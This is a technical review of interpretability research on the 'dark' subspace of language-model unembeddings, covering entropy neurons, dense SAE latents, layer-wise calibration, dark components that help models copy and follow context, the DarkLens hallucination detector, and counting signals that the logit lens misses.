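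Judged by average loss, GPT-2 can learn to do almost as well without this way of adjusting its confidence. On web text without unfamiliar tokens, the retrained models' average loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model, and longer retraining did not close the gap.

On text that included unfamiliar tokens, such as control characters left over from formatting, the largest model without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but a mean loss of 130, against the original's 2.44. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high mean to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. This overconfidence may have little to do with entropy neurons. Normalisation gives every state the same length before the unembedding, which limits how large any logit can get. Without it, an unusually long state can produce enormous logits whatever the entropy neurons do.

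### The same signal in a sparse autoencoder

Interpretability researchers often work with learned directions instead of individual neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden state from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each entry in the dictionary, called a *latent*, has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable thing and is active only when that thing appears in the text.

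Some autoencoder latents are active on 10 to 50% of all tokens, and researchers suspected that these *dense* latents were artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argued in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) that many of them represent real signals. They deleted the directions of the dense latents from the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which produced hardly any dense latents. Deleting the directions of the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite vectors. Since a latent's activation cannot be negative, an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

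Some of these latents mainly represent the null space. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues examined an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on the state after Gemma 2 2B's last layer. For 99.6% of the latents, less than a fifth of the encoder vector's length lay in the ten darkest directions of the unembedding. Of the roughly 60 others, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of all the autoencoder's dense latents. Projecting them onto the vocabulary, as one would to label them with the logit lens, mostly returned tokens that the model had rarely seen in training, which don't show what the latents do.

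To test whether the model uses these directions, researchers fixed the hidden state's component along each latent's decoder vector at a constant value, on 10,000 tokens of web text. For some latents, this shifted the entropy of the model's predictions much more than it did for 50 randomly chosen latents. Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and removing its signal made the model more confident. Freezing the divisor of the final RMSNorm made the shift much smaller. The combined activation of this latent and its opposite also closely tracked this entropy.

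This supports the account of entropy neurons with a different method and another model, although the two studies share several authors. It also shows that the mechanism can be found without looking at single neurons, since the latents describe the total signal in the stream, whichever components wrote it.

Other latents in the null space had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues speculate that some of them track the attention sink. That would explain why removing them after the last layer does no harm, because no attention heads follow. But most of them are active too often to fit this explanation well. A dense latent responds to at least one token in ten, while strong sinks occur at only a few positions in a text. These latents might instead represent leftovers from earlier layers.

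### Does confidence settle only in the last layer?

A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch between the two. To compute it, we group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

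Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to measure this error layer by layer on the multiple-choice MMLU benchmark. In Phi-2, accuracy started rising at layer 22 and levelled off at about layer 26. The calibration error kept growing until about layer 28, as the model became overconfident, and then fell over the last few layers while accuracy hardly changed. Llama-3-8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B showed similar patterns. Joshi and colleagues call this late fall in error the *confidence correction phase* and conclude that several layers contribute to calibration.

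To test whether the dark directions affect calibration, Joshi and colleagues also deleted the smallest 5, 10 or 15% of the singular values from Phi-2's unembedding matrix. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the calibration error rose or fell slightly. They take this to mean that the null space has only a small role in calibration.

But this test doesn't remove the effect of entropy neurons. It changes the unembedding matrix, not the hidden state, so the dark component still lengthens the state and the normalisation still divides by the larger number. In the toy case, the same operation would replace the 0.01 in A's row with zero. A's probability would go from 0.679 to 0.676, and nearly all of the flattening would remain. Testing the effect through the norm would require deleting the dark component from the state *before* the final normalisation. The result shows only that the dark directions'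 direct effect on the logits matters little for calibration on these questions.

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction that controls confidence. They took Phi-2's last three updates to the residual stream, scaled each to length one, and averaged them. Adding this vector to the stream lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A vector computed from the humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. It did not carry over to Mistral or LLaMA 2.

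The vector does not lie mainly in the null space, which they see as a sign that this mechanism differs from entropy neurons. The vector may still work partly through the norm. Adding any vector that is long enough and roughly perpendicular to the state lengthens the state, which flattens the prediction and so reduces overconfidence. Comparing the vector with random vectors of the same length would be a fair test of whether its direction is special.

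A more basic difficulty with measuring calibration at intermediate layers is that the unembedding was trained to read the final state, so its confidence at any other layer may be wrong for that reason alone. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examined this in recursive language models, which can apply the same layers repeatedly. For each depth at which it stopped the computation, it found the softmax temperature that gave the best-calibrated predictions. A temperature of 1 means no correction is needed, and a higher one means the model is overconfident. In models trained at one fixed depth, the temperature stayed between 1.38 and 1.63 at every shortened depth and dropped to about 1 only at the full depth. In models trained at varying depths, it was close to 1 throughout.

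Some of the overconfidence that Joshi and colleagues found in the later layers could therefore come from the readout, but probably not all of it, because the error in Phi-2 fell over several layers instead of all at once at the end. Massive activations could also distort such readings. If a late layer removes a large dark component, the lens will show rising confidence at that layer even if the visible part of the state hasn't changed.

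*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* uses the tuned lens, which reduces the readout problem by applying a separate correction for each layer. Across 12 datasets and five models, the probability of the model's final answer changed through the layers in largely the same way whether or not the model was certain. This gives no sign that models process uncertain answers differently on the way to the output. It is compatible with a late adjustment by entropy neurons, which only have to rescale the prediction from the earlier layers.

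### Confidence after instruction tuning

Chat models are trained further after they learn to predict text, and this tends to affect their confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers across question-answering tasks, and that instruction tuning systematically breaks this calibration. The extra training may damage the entropy neurons.

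*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for such damage by comparing base models with their further-trained versions. In each model, it took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and selected the ten with the lowest logit variance. The base and further-trained models shared most of these neurons, and the shared neurons had similar weights. The paper infers that entropy neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence.

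That seems too strong, because the comparison shows only that the neurons still write the same vectors, not that they are equally active on the same text. In GPT-2 Small, the activation of neuron 11.2378 depends on attention heads several layers earlier, and further training could change those heads without changing the neuron's output vector. Comparing activations, or capping the neurons in both versions of a model, would settle the question.

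Entropy neurons affect token probabilities but do not directly affect what a model says about its own certainty. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that a statement such as "I am 90% sure" is a readout of the probabilities with which the model chose its answer. The architecture limits how literally this can be true. Attention heads in the last layer read the states from before that layer's MLP, so what a last-layer entropy neuron writes at one position cannot reach later positions. When the model later describes its confidence, it can use signs of uncertainty from earlier layers and the token it produced, but not the entropy neuron's adjustment itself.

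## Does the dark subspace carry information about the context?

Attention heads read the residual stream, so they can carry a dark signal from a middle layer to later positions. A signal from the last layer can't reach those positions because no attention heads come after it. Cancedda had expected models to carry information about the text through dark signals, but gave up the idea after swapping dark components between prompts, because only the component at the BOS token seemed to affect the loss much.

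In October 2026, Alexandra Kuleshova and three colleagues revisited this question in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. In every experiment, they disturbed the dark components only at tokens other than BOS, which kept the main attention sink intact. The models became worse at using information from the context, although at most layers the disturbance had little effect on how well they predicted ordinary text.

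### Copying random tokens

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received 128 sequences of 64 random tokens, with each sequence written out twice. A model can't predict random tokens from what it has learned in training, so it can do well on the second copy only by looking up the first. Models normally do this almost perfectly.

The team then swapped dark components between sequences. For example, the 70th token of one sequence kept its visible part but received the dark part of the 70th token of another. The team rescaled each new state to the length of the original and repeated the swap in four consecutive layers, so the layers in between were unlikely to undo its effect.

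In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, this reduced copying accuracy almost to zero in every window starting between layers 4 and 20 (counting from zero). The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On four standard text collections, the same swap left the loss close to normal in most windows, and below that of a much smaller model from the same family. However, swapping in the last four layers severely damaged both models, and swapping in the first four damaged Llama, so the team left these windows out of the main comparison.

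The experiment also narrows down what the dark components contain, because the swap removes only signals that depend on the particular tokens. The donor token stands at the same position in a sequence with the same structure, so the swap preserves any signal that depends only on position or only marks the text as a repetition.

Induction heads offer a plausible explanation. In the usual account, an earlier head stores information at each position about the preceding token, and the induction head uses this to find the position where the current token came just before, then copies the token there. If part of this information lies in dark directions, the swap replaces it with information from another sequence, and the induction head can't find the right position. The team suggests more generally that dark directions may carry information that guides attention heads, but has not traced a pathway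 by which this happens.

### A control with the same general damage

Copying might be fragile, so that any disturbance of the residual stream impairs it first. To check this, the team looked for another disturbance that did as much general harm as the dark swap. For each window of layers, they measured how much the dark swap raised the loss on WikiText-2, then widened a band from the middle of W_U's spectrum until swapping that band raised the loss by the same amount, to within 0.01.

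In layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, the matching band and the dark subspace each had 205 directions. The two swaps did equal damage to ordinary text, but only the dark swap destroyed copying. This is probably the cleanest comparison in the study. Elsewhere the control often had to be much wider, up to 3,891 of the 4,096 directions in the last window of the Llama model. In that model's layers 24 to 27, the control raised the loss on the second copy more than the dark swap did, although copying accuracy still fell further under the dark swap.

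The control matches the damage to ordinary text but not how far each swap moves the state. Dark components can be long, so exchanging 205 of them may move a state further than exchanging 205 middle components. For this reason, Xu's experiments on the final layer used random changes of equal length. Using the same control in the middle layers would show whether the dark directions are special or merely hold more of the state.

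### Following a passage that is wrong

Random tokens are unlike the text people normally give a model, so the experiments also used questions with a doctored passage that supports a different answer from the one the model learned in training. In one example from NQ-Swap, the question is who played Crocodile Dundee, and the passage names Gyanendra of Nepal instead of Paul Hogan. Similarly, a passage in ConflictQA names Herbert Croly as the author of Dale Carnegie's *How to Stop Worrying and Start Living*. A model that follows the passage should give the wrong name a lower average loss than the name it learned in training.

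For comparison, three sets of yes/no questions, such as "Is the city of Tokyo in Japan?", tested memory without a passage. The questions come from *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025).

Because these texts differ in length, the team shuffled dark components among the positions *within* each text, again sparing the first token and restoring each state's length. The scores below are for shuffling in layers 20 to 23. They give the share of examples in which the model preferred the passage's answer (first two rows) or the true answer (last three rows):

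| Test | Qwen3-8B, intact | Control | Dark | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Control | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Shuffling the dark components made Qwen3-8B ignore most of the altered passages in NQ-Swap but hardly affected its factual recall. The control had nearly the opposite effect. Llama showed the same pattern more weakly in these layers, but shuffling layers 16 to 19 instead lowered its NQ-Swap score to 0.54.

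It is hardly surprising that the control harms Qwen's factual recall, because matching the general damage of the dark shuffle required shuffling 2,648 directions, almost two thirds of the residual stream. The more informative result is that even this broad disturbance lowered the NQ-Swap score only to 0.81.

The effect grows as more of the dark directions are shuffled. In layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, shuffling only the darkest 32 directions lowered the NQ-Swap score from 0.88 to 0.76. Shuffling 64 lowered it to 0.63, 128 to 0.37, and all 205 to 0.22. The drop is roughly proportional to the number of directions up to 128, so whatever the model uses here seems to be spread across the band rather than confined to a few extremely dark directions.

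The team also scored a plausible wrong name that appeared in neither the passage nor the model's memory. The dark shuffle made this name and the remembered answer more likely by almost the same amount, so the score of 0.22 doesn't show that the model turns to its memory when it can't use the passage. The model apparently falls back on whatever sounds plausible. The dark components therefore seem to help it use the passage rather than choose between the passage and its memory.

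The comparison with factual recall has a weakness, because the memory questions are short and need only a yes or no, while the conflict questions require a name from a whole passage. By layer 20, a model may have finished most of the work on "Is the city of Tokyo in Japan?", leaving little for later shuffling to disrupt. A fairer test would be to ask the NQ-Swap questions without their passages and check whether the model still prefers "Paul Hogan" to another name under the same shuffle.

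Jin and colleagues found a similar division in query and key vectors, which contain unusually large values in particular regions. These values matter much more for understanding the given text than for recalling facts. Both studies may have found parts of the same retrieval process. Alternatively, the model could still answer short factual questions under many disturbances of attention that impair longer reading tasks.

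### Turning the signal up and down

Breaking something shows that a model needs it, but many kinds of damage can look alike. In a third experiment, the team therefore kept each token's own dark component and changed only its strength. Write h_d for the dark part of a state, h_v for the visible part and α for the strength of the intervention. The strengthened state is

(1 + α) h_d + (1 − α) h_v

which the team then rescaled to the original length. To weaken the dark part, they exchanged the plus and minus signs. With α at 0.2, the ratio of dark to visible grows by half, since 1.2/0.8 is 1.5. A state with a dark matter ratio (DMR) of 0.60 would then have one of about 0.75.

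Strengthening the dark part in layers 20 to 23 made both models follow the passage more often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. In Qwen3-8B, the gain lasted as α increased. In Llama, the gain peaked at an α of around 0.2 and then declined, probably because larger changes produce states unlike any the later layers received in training.

An improvement is hard to explain as general damage, so this is the best evidence that the dark components contribute to reading. But because of the rescaling, only the ratio of the dark part to the visible part matters, and the experiment can't distinguish a stronger dark signal from a weaker visible one. A weaker visible part might also favour the passage if it holds the remembered answer. Scaling the middle band had little effect in Qwen and the opposite effect in Llama. The paper's explanation for the Llama result is that strengthening the middle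 band weakens everything else, including the dark part.

### A detector for unfaithful answers

If dark components help a model use its context, a low DMR might indicate that an answer isn't based on the context. The team used this idea to build DarkLens, a detector for *faithfulness hallucinations*, which are claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support.

DarkLens combines two measurements, the DMR at one chosen layer and a score for how much the model draws on stored knowledge. The second score comes from *ReDeEP* (2024), an earlier detector. It applies the logit lens just before and just after an MLP block and measures how far the two word distributions differ. A large difference suggests that the block has added a prediction from memory. The score for one token is

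H = Σ PKS − β · DMR

where PKS is the stored-knowledge score, summed over a selection of layers, and β is a weight chosen on validation data. Averaging over the tokens of an answer gives the answer's score, and higher values mean that a hallucination is more likely. The detector thus uses the logit lens for one half of its score and a signal that the lens mostly omits for the other.

The usual measure for such detectors is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows results for answers to questions (MS MARCO) and for news summaries (CNN/DM). MaxProb is a simple score based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and LN-Entropy averages the entropy of its predictions:

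| Detector | MS MARCO: Mistral-7B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B | CNN/DM: Mistral-7B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkLens | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| *ReDeEP* | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| MaxProb | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

DarkLens does well on MS MARCO, though its lead over MaxProb with Mistral-7B is smaller than the variation between runs. On CNN/DM, DarkLens and the methods it was compared with are only a little better than guessing for the LLaMA 2 models. On XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries, DarkLens scores between 0.65 and 0.71 across six models.

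The comparison also leaves out two strong methods, Lookback Lens and the researchers' own INTRYGUE. The same four researchers had tested both a few months earlier, on the same data and with matching figures for most of the shared baselines (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*). On MS MARCO with LLaMA 2 13B, Lookback Lens, a trained classifier that uses attention weights, scored 0.76 and INTRYGUE scored 0.73, both above DarkLens's 0.72. On CNN/DM with Mistral-7B, INTRYGUE scored 0.69 and DarkLens scored 0.66. DarkLens's main advantage is that it needs neither attention maps nor a trained classifier.

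Comparing subspaces is more useful than ranking detectors for understanding what dark directions do. On MS MARCO with LLaMA 2 7B, the DMR alone scored 0.72 with the darkest 64 directions. The equivalent ratio scored 0.50 for 64 middle directions and 0.52 for 64 random ones. So the length of a state's dark part carries information about faithfulness, while the length of its projection onto an arbitrary small subspace carries almost none.

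But the correlation alone doesn't show that a faithful answer has *more* dark signal, because the DMR is a ratio and also falls when the visible part grows. If a model recalls an answer from memory, its MLPs may write strongly in favour of particular words, which lengthens the visible part and lowers the DMR. That would also explain why adding the stored-knowledge score improved on the DMR so little in most tests. Reporting the lengths of the two parts separately would show which one changes.

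### Why the 2024 experiments could miss it

The new results contradict the 2024 conclusion less than they seem to. Cancedda judged his swap by the average loss on short prompts, which could have missed a copying deficit. Short prompts contain little for a model to copy, and in the newer study, the copying deficit in Qwen3-8B barely affected the average loss on ordinary text.

The interventions and the models also differ. Cancedda changed the state after a single layer, and later layers could partly restore what was missing. The newer study changed four layers in a row. Cancedda used LLaMA 2 base models from 2023. The newer study used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are later models with further training and differ considerably from each other.

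The detector results weakly connect the two sets of models. The DMR at ordinary tokens also predicts faithfulness in the chat versions of LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, which suggests that dark components at those tokens carry some information in that family too. Running the repeated random sequences through LLaMA 2 13B and swapping the dark components there would test this more directly.

*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* presents its findings as contrary to the view that the dark subspace *primarily* serves sinks. Its experiments can't establish this, because they never disturb the BOS token and so can't compare the subspace's role in sinks with its role in carrying context. Deleting the dark part at BOS alone ruins LLaMA 2's predictions in general, while disturbing it elsewhere mostly impairs one ability. Sinks could still be the most important use of the dark subspace for overall performance, with context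 as a second use that the earlier tests couldn't detect.

Sinks could also explain the new results. Leaving the first token unchanged doesn't protect the secondary sinks, which *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* describes in the middle layers. Several of the windows with strong effects in Qwen3-8B are also in the middle layers. Shuffling dark components could move a secondary sink's signal to an arbitrary token, which would then draw attention away from the passage.

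This seems less likely for Llama. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found only one sink in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on prose, always at the BOS token. The kind of damage doesn't fit well either, since Cancedda suspected that a model without sinks copies too much, but here the models copy too little. An easy way to rule this explanation out would be to spare all heavily attended tokens, not just the first.

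### Neurons that suppress copying

In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), Zineddine Tighidet and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite: entropy neurons in the last layer, which write mostly in dark directions, discourage a model from copying its context.

The researchers used prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat its opening for the model to complete, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether the model's answer came from the prompt ("Italy"), from memory ("France") or from neither. They then fixed the entropy neurons at their average activation and compared the changes in answers with those from fixing 100 random sets of neurons, each the same size. With the entropy neurons fixed, Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, changed its answer about Kentucky's official language from "English" to the prompt's "Japanese".

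Fixing the neurons changed the source of only 1.0% of answers in Phi-1.5, 0.5% in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 0.1 to 0.3% in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2. Nearly all the random sets changed fewer answers in Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, but in Mistral-7B about one random set in eleven changed at least as many.

Most of the new copying also replaced answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of these answers switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Only 0.5% of the answers from memory switched, compared with 0.9% for random neurons. Only Mistral-7B showed a clear shift from memory to prompt, at 2.2% compared with 0.6%. The neurons therefore seem to reduce copying slightly, but there is little evidence that they generally keep the prompt from overriding the model's memory.

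It is a bit surprising that the neurons change any answers at all. The models always chose the top-scoring token, and dividing all logits by the same number leaves that token on top. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the changes must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effect on the logits and not from the rescaling for which entropy neurons are known. (In models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, rescaling can alter the ranking a little, because the normalisation adds a fixed vector after dividing.)

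The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages, and signals in dark directions need not all have the same function. A dark component in layer 20 can help later heads find the right word in the passage. A neuron in the last layer acts after all attention has finished, so it can only adjust a prediction that the heads have already shaped.

Induction heads and entropy neurons may even be connected. Stolfo and colleagues showed that induction heads activate an entropy neuron when GPT-2 Small repeats text. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova and colleagues looked for the same link when models answer questions about a given text. For correct answers during which the induction heads were especially active, they replaced the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their averages. The loss and the entropy rose more than when they did this to five random heads, so the induction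 heads had supported the correct answer. The entropy neurons also became less active. When they instead fixed the activations of 30 entropy neurons at their averages, the entropy fell.

So induction heads seem to both make the copied answer more likely and activate neurons that limit the model's confidence in it. This would explain why dark signals can support copying in the middle layers and restrain it slightly at the end.

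### From an effect to a mechanism

Nobody has traced a complete circuit from a component that writes a dark signal about the text to a head that reads it. The published tests of the dark swap measure losses and answers, not attention weights. If induction heads use the dark components to locate the correct earlier token, swapping those components should shift the heads' attention away from it. The attention might go to other words or to the sink. Kuleshova and colleagues found that when a model hallucinates, induction heads concentrate more of their attention on single tokens, often punctuation marks or brackets. They take this as a sign that the heads are inactive. If the swap had the same effect, dark signals at ordinary tokens would help determine whether a head retrieves something or uses a sink, and the two proposed roles of the subspace would be closely related.

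The causal evidence about context also comes from one team and two models of 8 billion parameters. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, a preprint by Guda (2026), covers eighteen models with up to 120 billion parameters and finds that models need directions weakly aligned with the prediction to generate text. But it separates out only the predicted token's unembedding vector and the few directions in which prompts differ most, and treats the thousands of remaining dimensions as one region. Most of that region lies outside the darkest 5%, so the result doesn't show whether larger models also use the dark subspace to read their context.

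## Does the dark subspace explain everything the logit lens misses?

No, the logit lens can also miss signals outside the dark subspace. A direction is dark if it has little effect on the logits of the vocabulary as a whole, but people who use the logit lens usually look for one particular word, such as the answer to a question. A signal may affect the logits of other tokens but not those of the few that could express the answer. Later layers may still have to convert the signal into a form that the unembedding can map to the answer, or they may overwrite it. Research from 2026 on how models count gives examples of all three.

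### A direction that only some tokens respond to

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a state with two entries, (0.5, 3), and leave the final normalisation aside:

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 7 | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| cats | (0, 2) | 6 |
| dogs | (0, −2) | −6 |

Suppose the model stores the number of cats in a text in the second entry. If the count rises from 3 to 7, the logits of "3" and "7" don't change, so anyone who compares only the number tokens reads "3" both times. But the second entry isn't dark, because it has the larger singular value (2.83, compared with 1.41 for the first). The logit of "cats" rises from 6 to 14.

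Real models have many dimensions that can carry signals like this. In Qwen3-8B, the nine rows of the unembedding matrix for the digits 1 to 9 span at most nine of the 4,096 dimensions, so at least 4,087 dimensions are perpendicular to every digit row. The dark subspace has only 205 dimensions, so most of what doesn't show up in the digits' logits must show up in the logits of other tokens.

### Readable counts and wrong answers

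In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short passages and asked questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" The right answer was always 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12. Garcia then trained a *linear probe*, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state. When the probe was given the average of the hidden states at all the words for the animal asked about, its R² was 0.997, so its predictions accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the counts. For these six counts, that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2, so rounding the prediction would nearly always give the right number.

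The logit lens did much worse on the same averaged states. Its highest-scoring number was right for at most 23.4% of 500 prompts, at layer 21. Always guessing the same count would be right for about 17%. At the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer, the lens's accuracy peaked at 41.6% at layer 26.

The gap is real, but averaging the states exaggerates it. Suppose the state at each cat contains only a running count, so the third cat's state contains a 3. The average over n cats is then (n + 1)/2, so a probe can recover n even if no single state contains the total. A probe at the last token avoids this problem, and Garcia's probe there still got the right number 96% of the time from the layer 2 state, on counts from 1 to 9.

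The lens also does better on small counts. By layer 30, it was right at the last token for about 73% of prompts with a count of 1 to 3, but it was never right for more than about 10% of those with a count of 12. Qwen3-8B writes 12 as two tokens, so a method that shows only the next token was bound to do badly on it.

By the same measure, the model's own final prediction was right for only 38.6% of the prompts, so the lens at layer 26 was about as accurate as the model. The lens missed a count that was present in the state, but it showed fairly well how the model was going to answer.

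### Is the count direction dark?

To explain the gap, Garcia compared the probe's direction with the unembedding rows of the number tokens. The absolute cosine averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 at any layer, compared with 0.013 for random directions. A probe for the token the model was about to produce had a cosine of 0.115, so a signal that the model does output can have a much higher cosine, even in 4,096 dimensions.

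These cosines are hard to interpret because the direction from which a probe best reads a count differs from the direction in which the state moves when the count grows. A probe avoids directions in which the state also varies for other reasons, but the logits respond to the whole movement. Garcia also tried a probe based on the difference between average states, which follows the movement more closely. Its cosine was 0.038, about three times the random value, although Garcia describes it as near random.

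Small differences in the cosine may also matter a lot. When Garcia retrained the digit rows on counting examples, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 51.5%, but the cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, still below the 0.032 that the paper treats as practically perpendicular.

None of this shows that the count direction is dark, and its cosines are weak evidence that it isn't. A direction is dark when it produces only small responses, so its cosines, averaged over the vocabulary, must be smaller than a random direction's. The count direction's cosines are about the same as those of a random direction, which would be about 5% dark. But this evidence covers only the number tokens, which may not be typical of the vocabulary.

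Qwen3-14B's low average cosine could easily be chance. In one analysis it was 0.006, about half the random value, and Garcia infers that the misalignment gets worse with scale. But the digit rows of the 8B model point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.735 between them. If the same holds for the 14B model, a random vector that is nearly perpendicular to one digit row will often be nearly perpendicular to all of them.

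Garcia did not measure the count direction's dark share, the fraction of its squared length that lies in the dark subspace. This direct test needs only the weights and the probe, and a share far above 5% would suggest that the subspace is involved. Garcia also did not train separate probes on the dark and visible parts of the state to see which contains the count.

### Retraining nine rows

If the digit rows point the wrong way, turning them should help. Garcia retrained only these nine rows, which have 36,864 parameters. For comparison, Garcia left the unembedding alone and trained small additions to the query and value matrices of every attention block, using a method called *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), with 7.67 million parameters. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the right count when it could choose only among digits, when it could choose any next token, and when it wrote freely:

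| Change to the model | Digits only | Any next token | Free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Queries and values | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

(The 60.3% comes from a version that Garcia trained to beat all other tokens as well, and the 83.1% includes some letter counting and addition.)

The retrained rows worked well for small counts, but accuracy fell from 92% for a count of 1 to 31% for a count of 7. The rows failed completely in free writing because the model began with words such as "Let's see" and produced no digit within the allowed length. When Garcia restricted the model to digits, accuracy returned to 59.2%.

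This repair is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks, because retraining nine rows on labelled counts amounts to training a linear probe on the final state and installing it in the model. The retraining will work whenever the final state encodes the count linearly, whatever made the original rows unsuitable.

*RepProbe* (2026), which tests whether video models can count repeated actions, draws a stronger conclusion from this kind of comparison. It argues that if a linear probe on the final state beats the model's own answer, the fault must lie in the output pathway, because the unembedding could compute anything the probe can. The logic holds, but the comparison slightly favors the probe, which only has to work for one task. The unembedding's row for "7" must also work for dates, prices and page numbers.

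Garcia thinks the misalignment arises because training pulls each digit's row towards the average state that precedes that digit, and in most text this state has nothing to do with counting. In line with this, retraining the rows on counting raised the cosine, while retraining them on arithmetic left it almost unchanged.

*The Unembedding Bottleneck*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, reaches the same diagnosis for single-digit counts. They report that the count stays linearly readable through the last layer, in a subspace orthogonal to the digit tokens' part of W_U. They then used probes to guide a low-rank correction of W_U that changed about 0.001% of the parameters. By their account, this restored counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models while preserving general capabilities. The bottleneck concerns the digit tokens,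 so it is not a null space of the whole matrix. Measuring how much of the count subspace is dark would be just as informative here.

The other repair, to the queries and values, casts some doubt on whether the *unembedding* is at fault. It left W_U unchanged but worked better than new digit rows. At the last layer, it improved the correct digit's median rank in the vocabulary from about 56,000 to 1. The original digit rows can evidently express a count if the earlier layers deliver it in a direction that those rows pick up.

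### When later layers do the converting

A count at layer 2 doesn't have to align with the digit rows of the unembedding matrix, because more than thirty layers can still transform it. Garcia's tests with more natural prompts, such as "In the park, I saw ... How many dogs did I see?", give some evidence for this. When Qwen3-8B could write up to 15 tokens in reply, the first number it wrote was right 88.7% of the time. Yet the best probe, at layer 1, had an average cosine of only 0.015 with the digit rows, the same as for the prompts on which the model mostly failed. So the model can answer correctly even when the count direction in an early layer is nearly orthogonal to the digit rows, although being able to write a few other words before the number may have helped.

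Here the lens gives a misleading picture of the state instead of omitting part of it. In the toy vocabulary, a large second entry makes the lens show "cats". A later layer could multiply the second entry by a suitable weight and write the result into the first entry, which affects the logits of the digits. A user who sees "cats" at an early layer and "3" at a later one might then conclude that the model started counting late, although the state already contained the count at the early layer.

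In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested this kind of conversion by editing states. They gave six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters strings of identical items to count. At the last token of the prompt, a linear readout in the early layers matched the true count 69 to 96% of the time. The readout matched the count less often towards the last layer, even for strings short enough for the models to count reliably.

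Changing the count that a probe reads at the last token had essentially no effect on the answer. When Dai and Fan instead copied in the complete final-layer state from a prompt with a different count, the model began its answer as it would have for that other prompt. This happened even when they reset the probe-readable count to its original value. So the model does not use the count that the probe reads at the last token to produce its answer.

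The models seem to use the count at other positions. Shifting it at all the item positions from the middle layers onwards moved the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added. Random shifts of the same size had little effect. The answer then reaches the output through a small subspace tied to the answer tokens, which fills up over a few late layers. The same subspace fills at nearly the same depth when the model copies or looks up a number, so it is used for numbers in general. The shift had no effect in the other three models, and it is unclear how they pass the count on.

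Dai and Fan chose directions by how well they predict the count, not by their place in the spectrum of W_U, so their edits don't show whether the dark subspace carries the count before its conversion. It may, since *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* found that copying depends on dark components at ordinary tokens in the middle layers. One could test this by repeating the shift at the item positions with only the dark part of the count direction, and then with only the visible part, scaled to the same length.

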